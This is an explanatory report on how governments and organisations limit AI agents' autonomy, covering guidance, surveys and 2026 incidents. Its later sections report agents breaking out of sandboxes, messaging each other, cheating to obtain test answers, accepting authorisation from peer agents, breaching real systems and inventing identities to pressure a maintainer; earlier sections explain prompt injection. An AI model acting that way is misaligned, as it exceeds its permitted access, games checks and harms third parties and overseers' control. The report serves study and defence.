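# Limits on the autonomy of AI agents: how governments and organisations set them, and why

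## What an AI agent is, and what it means to limit its autonomy

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the person to act on it, an agent can search files, correct a spreadsheet and send an email itself. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle back-office work, and financial firms also use them to detect fraud, as Reuters (2026) reported.

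Limiting an agent's autonomy means deciding in advance what it may do without a person's agreement. A law can reserve a decision for a human official. A company can give its agent a login that opens only some folders, or have an employee confirm every payment above a certain sum. Many governments, regulators and companies introduced limits like these in 2026.

There is no consensus on what counts as an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published for organisations that deploy agents. Most definitions describe a system that plans, decides and acts over several steps with some independence. Programs that do this by following fixed rules have existed for decades, but the recent restrictions mostly concern agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model that powers chatbots.

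### The parts of an agent and its working loop

The model interprets the request and chooses what to do next. It takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a calendar without tools. A tool is any software that the agent can call on, from a web search to a payment system. Memory stores information beyond a single exchange. An agent needs it because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time and retains little or nothing between sessions. The model also does most of the planning, since developers train models to write out the steps that a task requires.

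Ordinary software surrounds all this, passing text to the model, running the tools and handling failures. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness in *Externalization in LLM Agents*. They argue that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from changing the harness without changing the model. Permissions and approval steps are also part of the harness, so an organisation can restrict an agent without altering its model.

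Suppose a manager asks an agent to move Thursday's budget meeting to the following week, at a time that suits all four people. The harness combines her request with the agent's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and passes the text to the model. The model drafts a plan to find the meeting, check the four calendars, pick a time, change the entry and tell everyone. Then it produces a tool call, which is a single request by an agent to a piece of software, such as to read a file, send an email or make a payment. The first call requests Thursday's entries from the calendar program. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the request and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and produces the next call.

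The agent may repeat the loop of reading, deciding, calling a tool and reading the result a dozen times. Three of the calendars show a free hour on Tuesday. The fourth person works for a supplier and her calendar is not visible, so the agent emails her. She replies that she can only do Wednesday, so the agent checks the other three calendars again and finds a slot at four o'clock. It changes the entry and sends out the new time. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message to the manager without calling another tool.

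The manager chose the outcome and left the steps open. Nobody decided that the agent should write to a supplier. It did so because of a result it read along the way, and another run of the same request might have gone differently. But the agent acted on the outside world only through tool calls, which the harness can inspect, refuse or hold back. This gives the harness less control over a computer-use agent, which operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Its single tool lets it do nearly everything a person could do at that machine, so a list of permitted tools does little to confine it.

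The loop has a weakness, because the supplier's reply enters the same stream of text as the manager's request and the model has no fully reliable way to tell information from orders. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a line in the supplier's email might get the agent to forward the budget file to an outside address, if the agent has permission to send files. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six cyber security agencies, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware.

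An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. In the meeting example, one sub-agent might collect people's availability while another books a room. Some systems create sub-agents by themselves as they work. Splitting a task this way can make agents easier to control, because each can have its own narrow set of tools. The one that books rooms, for example, needs no access to anyone's mail. But it can also make control harder. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see long chains of delegation, which makes responsibility for a mistake hard to trace.

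### Capability, authority and autonomy

An agent's capability is what it can do, its authority is what those who deploy it permit it to do, and its autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or checking each step. The three can easily vary independently, but people often confuse them, understandably, since a more capable agent tends to get more work and less checking.

Suppose the manager's company runs two other agents. One uses the strongest model available to compare thousands of contracts, and its account can open documents but cannot alter, delete or send them. The other uses a small, cheap model to tidy the shared calendar. Every night it deletes any entries it classifies as duplicates, and nobody checks the list first. The contract agent is far more capable, but the tidying agent is more likely to cause trouble because it has the authority to delete records and the autonomy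 to do so without review. If a secretary had to confirm each night's list, the tidying agent could still delete entries, but it would have lost most of its autonomy.

Capability still matters, and an agent that can only read can still cause harm. The contract agent might misreport a clause that someone then relies on. Its read-only account protects the contracts only if it really can't change them, and a stronger model could do more with any access that an administrator left open by accident. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to test regularly whether their agents can get past the safeguards around them.

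Organisations already separate ability from permission for their own staff. An employee who can do a job alone may still need a signature before doing it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, makes this comparison and proposes two separate judgements for each AI agent. The first is an assessment of what the agent could do, which sets an upper bound on its autonomy. The second is a decision about what it may do, which depends on the possible damage and on who will answer for it. Under this scheme, a highly capable system may get little freedom, while a weaker one may get more within a tight scope. The paper describes a data engineering agent at ExxonMobil that scored high on capability but received a lower level of permitted autonomy.

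Published frameworks divide these ideas differently. Zheng and colleagues distinguish capability from "allowed autonomy", a single scale that covers both what an agent may do and how closely people supervise it. IMDA distinguishes autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions open to it, which it also calls "authority" or "capabilities". Because IMDA treats those two words as names for the same thing, it is hard to describe the contract agent in its terms as both very able and tightly confined. On the scale used by Zheng and colleagues, taking away the tidying agent's right to delete and having a secretary check its actions may both count as a lower level, though the first removes a power and the second adds a check.

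The usual rule for setting an agent's authority is least privilege, a security rule older than AI that gives a user or program only the access its task requires. The agent that moved the meeting needed to read four people's free time for one week and to change one entry. Organisations often grant more because broad access is quicker to set up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They also want credentials to expire when the job is finished.

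Limits on autonomy give people back some control over what an agent does. Human approval means that a person must agree before the agent carries out a given action. Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people watch, correct or stop an agent, including approval. A log that someone reads the next day counts as oversight, and so does a button that pauses the agent halfway through a task. IMDA describes arrangements ranging from a person who approves every action to one who only observes, and acknowledges that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

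How much checking an action deserves depends partly on its reversibility, meaning how completely and easily someone can undo it. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves its changes to a version-control system, where a programmer can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. Office work falls in between. Anyone can move a calendar entry back, but nobody can unsend an email to a supplier. An action can also become harder to undo within a day. Moving the calendar entry back costs money once someone has bought a train ticket for the new date.

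### What an organisation can limit

The bluntest limit is not to use an agent at all. A company can forbid staff to install one, and a regulator can forbid a whole sector to use one for a given purpose. Short of that, an organisation can restrict which tasks an agent does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, which would presumably allow an agent to reschedule meetings but not to approve budgets.

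An agent's access is separate from its tasks, because an agent with a narrow task may have broad permissions. The guidance from the six agencies describes an agent that installs security updates and can write anywhere in a company's file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. It can do this because its permissions extend beyond its task to the logs, and nothing in the system stops a request from someone outside the privileged IT group.

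An organisation can give an agent the ability to take an action but require it to get approval first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for financial regulators worldwide, proposed that firms require approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above certain thresholds, Reuters reported.

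Running time and spending need separate limits, since a long series of harmless steps can become costly. Agents that keep replanning and passing an unclear task back and forth can multiply their tool calls until they strain the system. Software can stop this by interrupting long-running tasks. Spending includes both the money an agent pays out and the cost of running the model, which grows with each pass through the loop. The motive for limiting spending may have little to do with safety. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), about one in ten respondents worked for organisations where operating costs had constrained the use of AI agents.

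Most of these limits can be set either as an instruction to the model or as a barrier in the software around it. "Do not email anyone outside the company" is an instruction. It works only as long as the model follows it, and a prompt injection may lead the model to ignore it. A mail account that cannot send messages outside the company is a barrier, and it works whatever the model does. But it also prevents the agent from asking the supplier when she is free, so the manager has to do that instead.

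### How widely organisations use agents

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 52% reported active adoption of agentic AI. This includes 29% that were still running pilots and 23% that had gone further. Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). Firms assessed their own adoption, and because they volunteered for the survey, those already interested in AI were probably more likely to answer.

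Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people across industries and at all levels of their organisations between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share was 22%, almost unchanged from a year earlier. At the larger organisations, 31% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents that write software.

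Only the 52% includes pilots, so it isn't directly comparable with the 40%. A closer comparison is between the 23% of financial firms past the pilot stage and the 22% for smaller organisations in the McKinsey survey, since about two-thirds of the financial firms had no more than 500 employees. The two surveys' results are therefore closer than the headline figures suggest, though the surveys define the stages of adoption differently. Neither headline figure shows how much freedom the agents have, because a firm counts the same whether its agent waits for approval at every step or works through the night alone. Some of the firms adopting agents are uneasy about this. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 55% of financial firms named the loss of human oversight among the main risks of AI, compared with 42% of regulators.

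## The reasons given for caution

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from five countries advised organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They gave their reasons in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May and, in its summary, told organisations to limit agents' autonomy by denying them broad access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems.

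The guidance is not legally binding. The agencies describe it as general material, not legal advice, and accept no liability for losses by anyone who relies on it. A company that ignores it may still have to explain that choice to a regulator or an insurer after a breach.

The advice to stick to low-risk tasks seems slightly at odds with the rest of the document, much of which concerns agents that approve payments or could delete critical records. This is partly because the agencies want controls to stop an agent from drifting out of low-risk work into something more dangerous. They also recommend adding access and autonomy in phases. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) restated its position in July, it told organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expand from there. The advice is probably best read as a starting point, with no date set for moving beyond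 it.

### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five classes and give a hypothetical example of each. One class is privilege risks, which come from the access an agent holds. In the example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses. Through the agent, the attacker can alter contracts and approve payments, and this triggers no alert because the logs show only a trusted agent's actions. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few powers gets a more powerful program to act for them.

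Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation puts the system together. A customer support agent might check its permissions at start-up and then rely on the saved result all day. If an attacker compromises a scheduling component from an outside supplier, the agent keeps using the old permission for account changes that each needed a fresh check. If the agents are poorly separated, the attacker can then reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

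Behaviour risks concern what the agent itself does. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require a restart. Structural risks arise from the connections among agents, tools and outside services. For example, one agent might invent a fact, a second accept it as true and a third act on it, so the failure spreads even though no component has a serious bug. The last class of risk concerns accountability. If several agents share the work of approving a payment that turns out to be wrong, investigators may have only scattered logs and no clear way to tell which agent or design choice caused the mistake.

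The classes overlap, and several of the cases would be just as damaging with an ordinary program that had too much access. The agencies accept this, since they regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to manage them within their existing security arrangements. Their cases show how a failure could unfold, but the guidance has no figures on how often agents fail in these ways, or on whether they fail more often than whatever did the work before.

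### The argument in outline

The agencies never set out their reasoning as a series of premises, but it comes to something like this:

1. Agents sometimes act against the intentions of the people who use them.
2. An agent's authority limits the harm it can do when this happens.
3. Nobody can yet predict such failures reliably or rule them out by testing.
4. An agent's authority should therefore stay small until somebody can.

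The agencies reach a similar conclusion in their closing advice. Until evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

The conclusion holds only if the harm avoided outweighs the value of the work a freer agent would have done. An agent that sorts holiday photographs may fail unpredictably without doing much harm. The case for caution is much stronger for an agent that can pay suppliers or change medical records, because one failure could do more harm than months of saved labour would make up for.

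### How agents come to act against their users' intentions

The simplest cause is that an agent misreads its goal. When people state a goal, they leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Suppose a manager asks her agent to find an hour when four colleagues are free, and the agent can edit their calendars. It could delete somebody's dental appointment and report that everyone is free. The agencies call this specification gaming, meaning that a system technically achieves its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. The system need not be malicious, and a more capable agent may be better at finding such ways.

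In autumn 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned more bluntly that AI agents can "learn to cheat and learn to lie" or go "off-piste". TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an opinion article by an executive at the invoicing software company Basware, quotes him and explains that he was talking about automated trading. If a firm trains a trading agent to make profits, and manipulating the market is profitable, the training may reinforce manipulation even if nobody asked for it. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, had already argued that trading bots might learn that volatility is profitable and deliberately cause it, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*. In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, added that trading agents could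 collude, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

These are warnings about what could happen. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a Bank project, run with the Bank for International Settlements, that puts AI portfolio managers into simulated markets to see how they behave. "Cheat" and "lie" also suggest motives that a trading program need not have. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write more carefully of actions that people would interpret as deceptive, though the distinction may not matter much to a firm whose agent has misreported a trade.

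Prompt injection can misdirect even an agent that fully understands its user. The agencies list email, web search results and tool outputs as possible routes for an attack. A tool's description can also mislead agents, since they tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

An agent can also fail simply by making a mistake, and the chance of at least one mistake grows quickly with the length of the task. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time. To complete 99% of 20-step tasks without an error, it could make only about one mistake in every 2,000 steps.

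The 99% figure is illustrative, and both assumptions affect the result. Errors tend to cluster, because an agent that misunderstands the request will probably go wrong at several later steps too. At the same average error rate, clustering means more tasks are completed without errors, so the true share would be above 82%. Agents also read the result of each tool call and can notice that something failed. An agent that caught and repaired half its mistakes would finish about 90% of its 20-step tasks with no uncorrected errors. Many errors also do no harm except waste a little time. The calculation shows how a low error rate per step can add up to a substantial risk of error over a long task, but it doesn't predict how often a particular agent will fail.

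One objection is that models keep getting more reliable, so rules written for today's agents will soon be out of date. There is good evidence of rapid progress. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. Breeden told central bankers to prepare for further surprises.

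But longer tasks offset the gain. On the same simple arithmetic, an agent with half the error rate can take 40 steps and still succeed 82% of the time. If organisations respond to better models by giving them longer jobs, the share of jobs that go wrong may not fall. Trend lines of this kind also usually track the length of task that a model completes half the time, and that success rate is too low to justify letting it make payments alone. Prompt injection is a further difficulty, because an attacker can keep rewording a hidden instruction until one version works. A low error rate on ordinary emails is therefore weak evidence that an agent will safely handle an email written to cause an error.

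The objection is still partly right. The argument for caution is that agents should have little authority until people can predict their failures, so better evidence of reliability is a reason to relax the limits. The two sides then disagree about what evidence should count, and how soon.

### How far authority limits the harm

The main attraction of limiting an agent's authority is that it works without anyone having to know why agents fail. An agent that has no means of sending money, for example, cannot send it to the wrong person, whatever has gone wrong inside the model. The Basware executive makes a similar point in reply to Bailey. In his view, when an agent strays from its task, the fault lies with the organisation that let default settings decide what it could access. His company sells software to finance departments, so he has an interest in presenting good engineering as the solution,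 but he is largely right about a single agent doing a single job.

Combined permissions make it harder to judge how much authority an agent has. The best-known example is what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a prompt injection in the untrusted content can make it send the private data out.

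Removing any one of the three permissions prevents this theft. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only material that its owner wrote, an outsider cannot instruct it, and if it cannot communicate with the outside, the data stays where it is. Each permission looks harmless to an administrator who reviews it alone, but an office assistant that reads files, receives email and sends replies has all three from the start. The outside channel can also be hard to spot. An agent that can only open web pages can still leak information, because the address of a page can carry text to whoever runs the site.

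The trifecta concerns theft, so breaking it up does not make an agent safe in other respects. An agent with no outside channel could still follow a hidden instruction to delete records.

An agent that acts quickly can also do a lot of harm with little authority. If a company lets an agent make payments of up to £500 without approval, for example, the agent could pay out £180,000 in an hour by making one payment every ten seconds. The £500 limit keeps the loss small only if the company also caps total payments or somebody notices in time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so that errors and malicious behaviour go unseen. Breeden told her audience that it is unlikely to be realistic for a person to approve all of an agent's actions, Computer Weekly reported.

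Limits also help only if agents cannot get around them. The Australian Signals Directorate reports that in July, during a test for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards, its models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A very capable agent may be able to do things it is not permitted to do, and its operators may discover this only afterwards.

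The most serious gap in the outline above, at least for central banks, is that many agents can cause harm together even when each stays within its authority and does what its user intended. In November the Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen if agents at different institutions responded to similar information. Business Quarter reports the committee's concern that deposits and investments could move faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond when money started to drain away. For example, if millions of savers each had an agent that could only move their money to a safer bank, one worrying news report could set off all the agents within minutes. No bank or saver could prevent this by restricting a single agent more carefully, so regulators have their own reason to set limits.

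### Testing, and the comparison with software and staff

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners think that current tests cannot show in advance which agents will fail. Tests that could do so would let organisations give the other agents more freedom. Results can change with small differences in wording and from one scenario to the next, and tests capture only part of the conditions an agent meets in real use. The Directorate and its partners say that these gaps make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested.

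Rare failures would be hard to rule out even with perfect tests. If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. To show that an agent makes a disastrous payment less than once in 10,000 tasks, a company would need about 30,000 trials without such a payment, all resembling the agent's real work. It might have to repeat the trials after changing the model or adding a tool. The Financial Stability Board noted in an October 2026 report that agents' actions and capabilities can change as they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

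The six agencies still recommend a great deal of testing, including exercises in which specialists attack the agent before criminals do. Testing can find faults and help show that a fix works, but it is much worse at proving that no faults remain. An organisation needs something like that proof before it removes the other protections.

Companies already give real authority to ordinary software, which has bugs too, and to new clerks, though no employer can prove that a clerk won't steal or fall for a phishing email. The agencies give part of the reason for holding agents to a higher standard when they say that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. A conventional program usually makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, so a programmer can reproduce and fix it, while an agent may do something different each time.

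Clerks are unpredictable too, but employers have long experience of how people go wrong. The Financial Stability Board seems to have changed its mind about how far that experience applies to AI. In July it told financial institutions to treat AI as "synthetic employees". By October, PYMNTS reports, it had withdrawn that advice and was telling banks that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A hidden instruction that works on one copy of an agent will also probably work on many of the others, whereas clerks differ enough that a fraudulent email may fool one and not the next.

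These replies justify treating agents differently from staff, but they do not show that agents are worse. That would require comparing how often each makes mistakes at the same task and how much damage results, and the agencies offer no such comparison. For routine work with modest stakes, an agent may well be safer than a tired employee. An organisation with good records of its own errors can judge this better than any regulator.

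Using agents can also make it harder to establish who is responsible for a mistake. When a clerk makes a bad payment, the employer usually knows who did it and can ask why. When a chain of agents makes one, the employer may be unable to find out either, so it struggles to prevent the next failure, and the customer may not know whom to claim against. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee found that questions of liability and compensation remain open when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Before anyone can settle a claim, the bank has to establish which system started the transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

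### The cost of holding back

Caution also carries risks, as some of those who urge it acknowledge. In its October report, the Financial Stability Board told financial institutions to recognise "the risks of not adopting AI", including reduced competitiveness and a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats. The Australian Signals Directorate believes that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defenders. Attackers will use agents regardless of the guidance, so a bank that refuses to use them may become less safe as well as less productive.

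According to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*, Bailey called himself an "optimist on AI" in a speech in Zurich because it could raise productivity growth, but he also asked for more extensive testing of models before and after release. In a later interview with Politico, reported in the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *BoE'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), he compared setting limits on AI to raising children, who need the chance to do things as well as some boundaries. He thinks legislators should set those boundaries and that people will have to trust the technology. If he is right about trust, a badly controlled agent could delay AI's benefits more than a restriction would.

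Organisations that limit their agents still get most of the benefits of adopting them. A company can, for example, let an agent read its invoices and flag the suspicious ones without letting it pay any. Many financial firms appear to work this way. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of those who answered the full survey reported using agents to support decisions that people still controlled, according to Business Quarter. The share was 46% for agents that act within defined restrictions, 22% for agents with conditional autonomy and 2% for agents with broad autonomy, and firms could evidently report more than one kind. The figures do not show whether the firms hold back because they fear failure, because the rules are unclear, or because the agents are not yet good enough.

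The gains from giving agents more freedom are also easy to overstate. The Basware executive points out that an agent can process invoices faster but cause more corrections and disputes with suppliers later. For some repetitive tasks, an agent is the wrong solution. The six agencies suggest first asking whether the organisation could simplify the process or drop it.

Cyber defence is a harder case because the delay itself may do the damage. Suppose an agent watching a hospital's network at night sees what looks like an attack spreading between computers. It could disconnect the affected machines at once or wake an engineer and wait. Waiting may let the attack reach the patient records, but if the agent has misread the signs, disconnecting the machines may cut off equipment that a ward is using. In its July advice, the Australian Signals Directorate supports using agents for defence while keeping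 human approval for high-impact actions. Disconnecting a ward is plainly a high-impact action, but so is leaving it connected when an attack may be spreading.

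## Incidents in 2026 and the restrictions that followed

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system without its user's approval. The changes let the assistant book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

The harm was small, but it fell on somebody who had no say in whether to use the agent. The user could not have authorised the removal, since gym members presumably have no right to take each other off waiting lists. The agent could remove them only because the gym's software allowed it.

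The next day the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published a notice that treated the incident as specification gaming. ASD repeated for individuals the May advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and narrow access. It also told them to review and approve what their agents do, particularly when this may affect other people or outside services. It told companies that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly.

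The notice is only advice, and a user who followed its first recommendation could still have used the agent, because booking a gym class is a low-risk task. Requiring approval would have helped only if the agent had shown its user the removal itself, since a user asked only to confirm the booking would have agreed.

### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal, which researchers use for aggregated figures. After the portal blocked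 its access to some information, the agent found a way in and retrieved both public and non-public files.

The harm appears to have been slight. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The company had earlier told the government by email that the agent had also read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". He also described the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites as entirely normal, which seems too favourable given the agent's failed attempt at the Institute, one of the three.

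For nearly two months, human oversight failed both at OpenAI, which ran the agent, and at the agency whose files the agent opened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity, but did not write to the government until 10 September. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained about OpenAI's delay and said that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

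The government's first restrictions applied to its own computers. It closed the old portal and moved the data to a safer site, as described in Playtech's *După incidentul OpenAI, sistemele informatice intră sub lupă*. The Department of Home Affairs ordered every federal department and agency to look for weaknesses that AI could exploit, by the end of 2026 in the most important systems and by the end of March 2027 in the rest.

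The Australian government plans new rules for AI developers. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The recommendations include mandatory safety standards, a new regulator that can impose penalties, and a duty to report breaches within a fixed time. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent such conduct by an AI model. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no current law, although the police said they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

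Developers now decide whether to disclose an intrusion by one of their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. With such a law in place, the government would have learned of the intrusion by OpenAI's agent sooner, but the law would not have prevented it.

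### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it was already looking for other breaches. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their skill at cyber attacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the main account of the break-in. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computers where a program can act without affecting anything outside. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

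OpenAI agents that were stuck on their tasks found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. They then searched other companies' systems for solutions. Over several days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and collected credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July. The intrusion did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

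Much of this effort went into tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the intrusion. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the days of intrusion did not raise their scores.

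Some agents read the message board, judged that the others were attacking real infrastructure and declined to join in. One agent noted that running code at Hugging Face would go beyond its instructions, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued, although neither had the authority to approve this. An organisation that lets agents work together therefore has to make sure that they do not accept permission from each other.

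In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how serious this was. They fixed some of the faults and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

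OpenAI also commissioned an analysis from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. It asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the intrusion but leaves out the weeks in which the agents first learned to communicate, and most of a later episode in which they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The public depends largely on the company's own account of what happened outside those dates.

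OpenAI had run the test without many of the protections that surround its public products. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and harness of its public chatbot, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence, because the company had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors, and they may not detect a different kind of failure.

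Most of the restrictions that followed were software barriers. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, built more isolated sandboxes and cut connections to the internet. It now requires monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, use tools during training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

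### Tests at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its agents had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cyber security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests, some as early as April, involved three models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 produced ran on 15 systems. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the training environments it considered higher-risk.

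The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber security challenge on seven models. In each run, an agent had to attack a simulated network, for example to find protected data. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations, by AISI's count.

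In the most serious sequence of actions, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent files to real people and planted instructions meant for other AI systems. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

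AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity, as it does to find out the most a model can do. The agents had no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people or to keep their internet use within the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents went beyond the limits of the test even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI cannot tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

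These agents used internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools. Unlike the agents at OpenAI, they did not break out of a sandbox, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also noted. AISI had violated the principle of least privilege by giving them access to the whole internet when they needed only a few sources of software. AISI admits that it had judged this acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

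AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped every run within an hour and cut internal access to the most capable models. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and is adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

### From incidents to a failure rate

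The 19 actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but this rate is a poor guide to agents in general. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models had no recorded incidents in a combined 44 runs. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, that record is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 7% under the same conditions, and the rate for any one of the five could be higher.

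The ten runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. Some of the failures therefore helped to cause others. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

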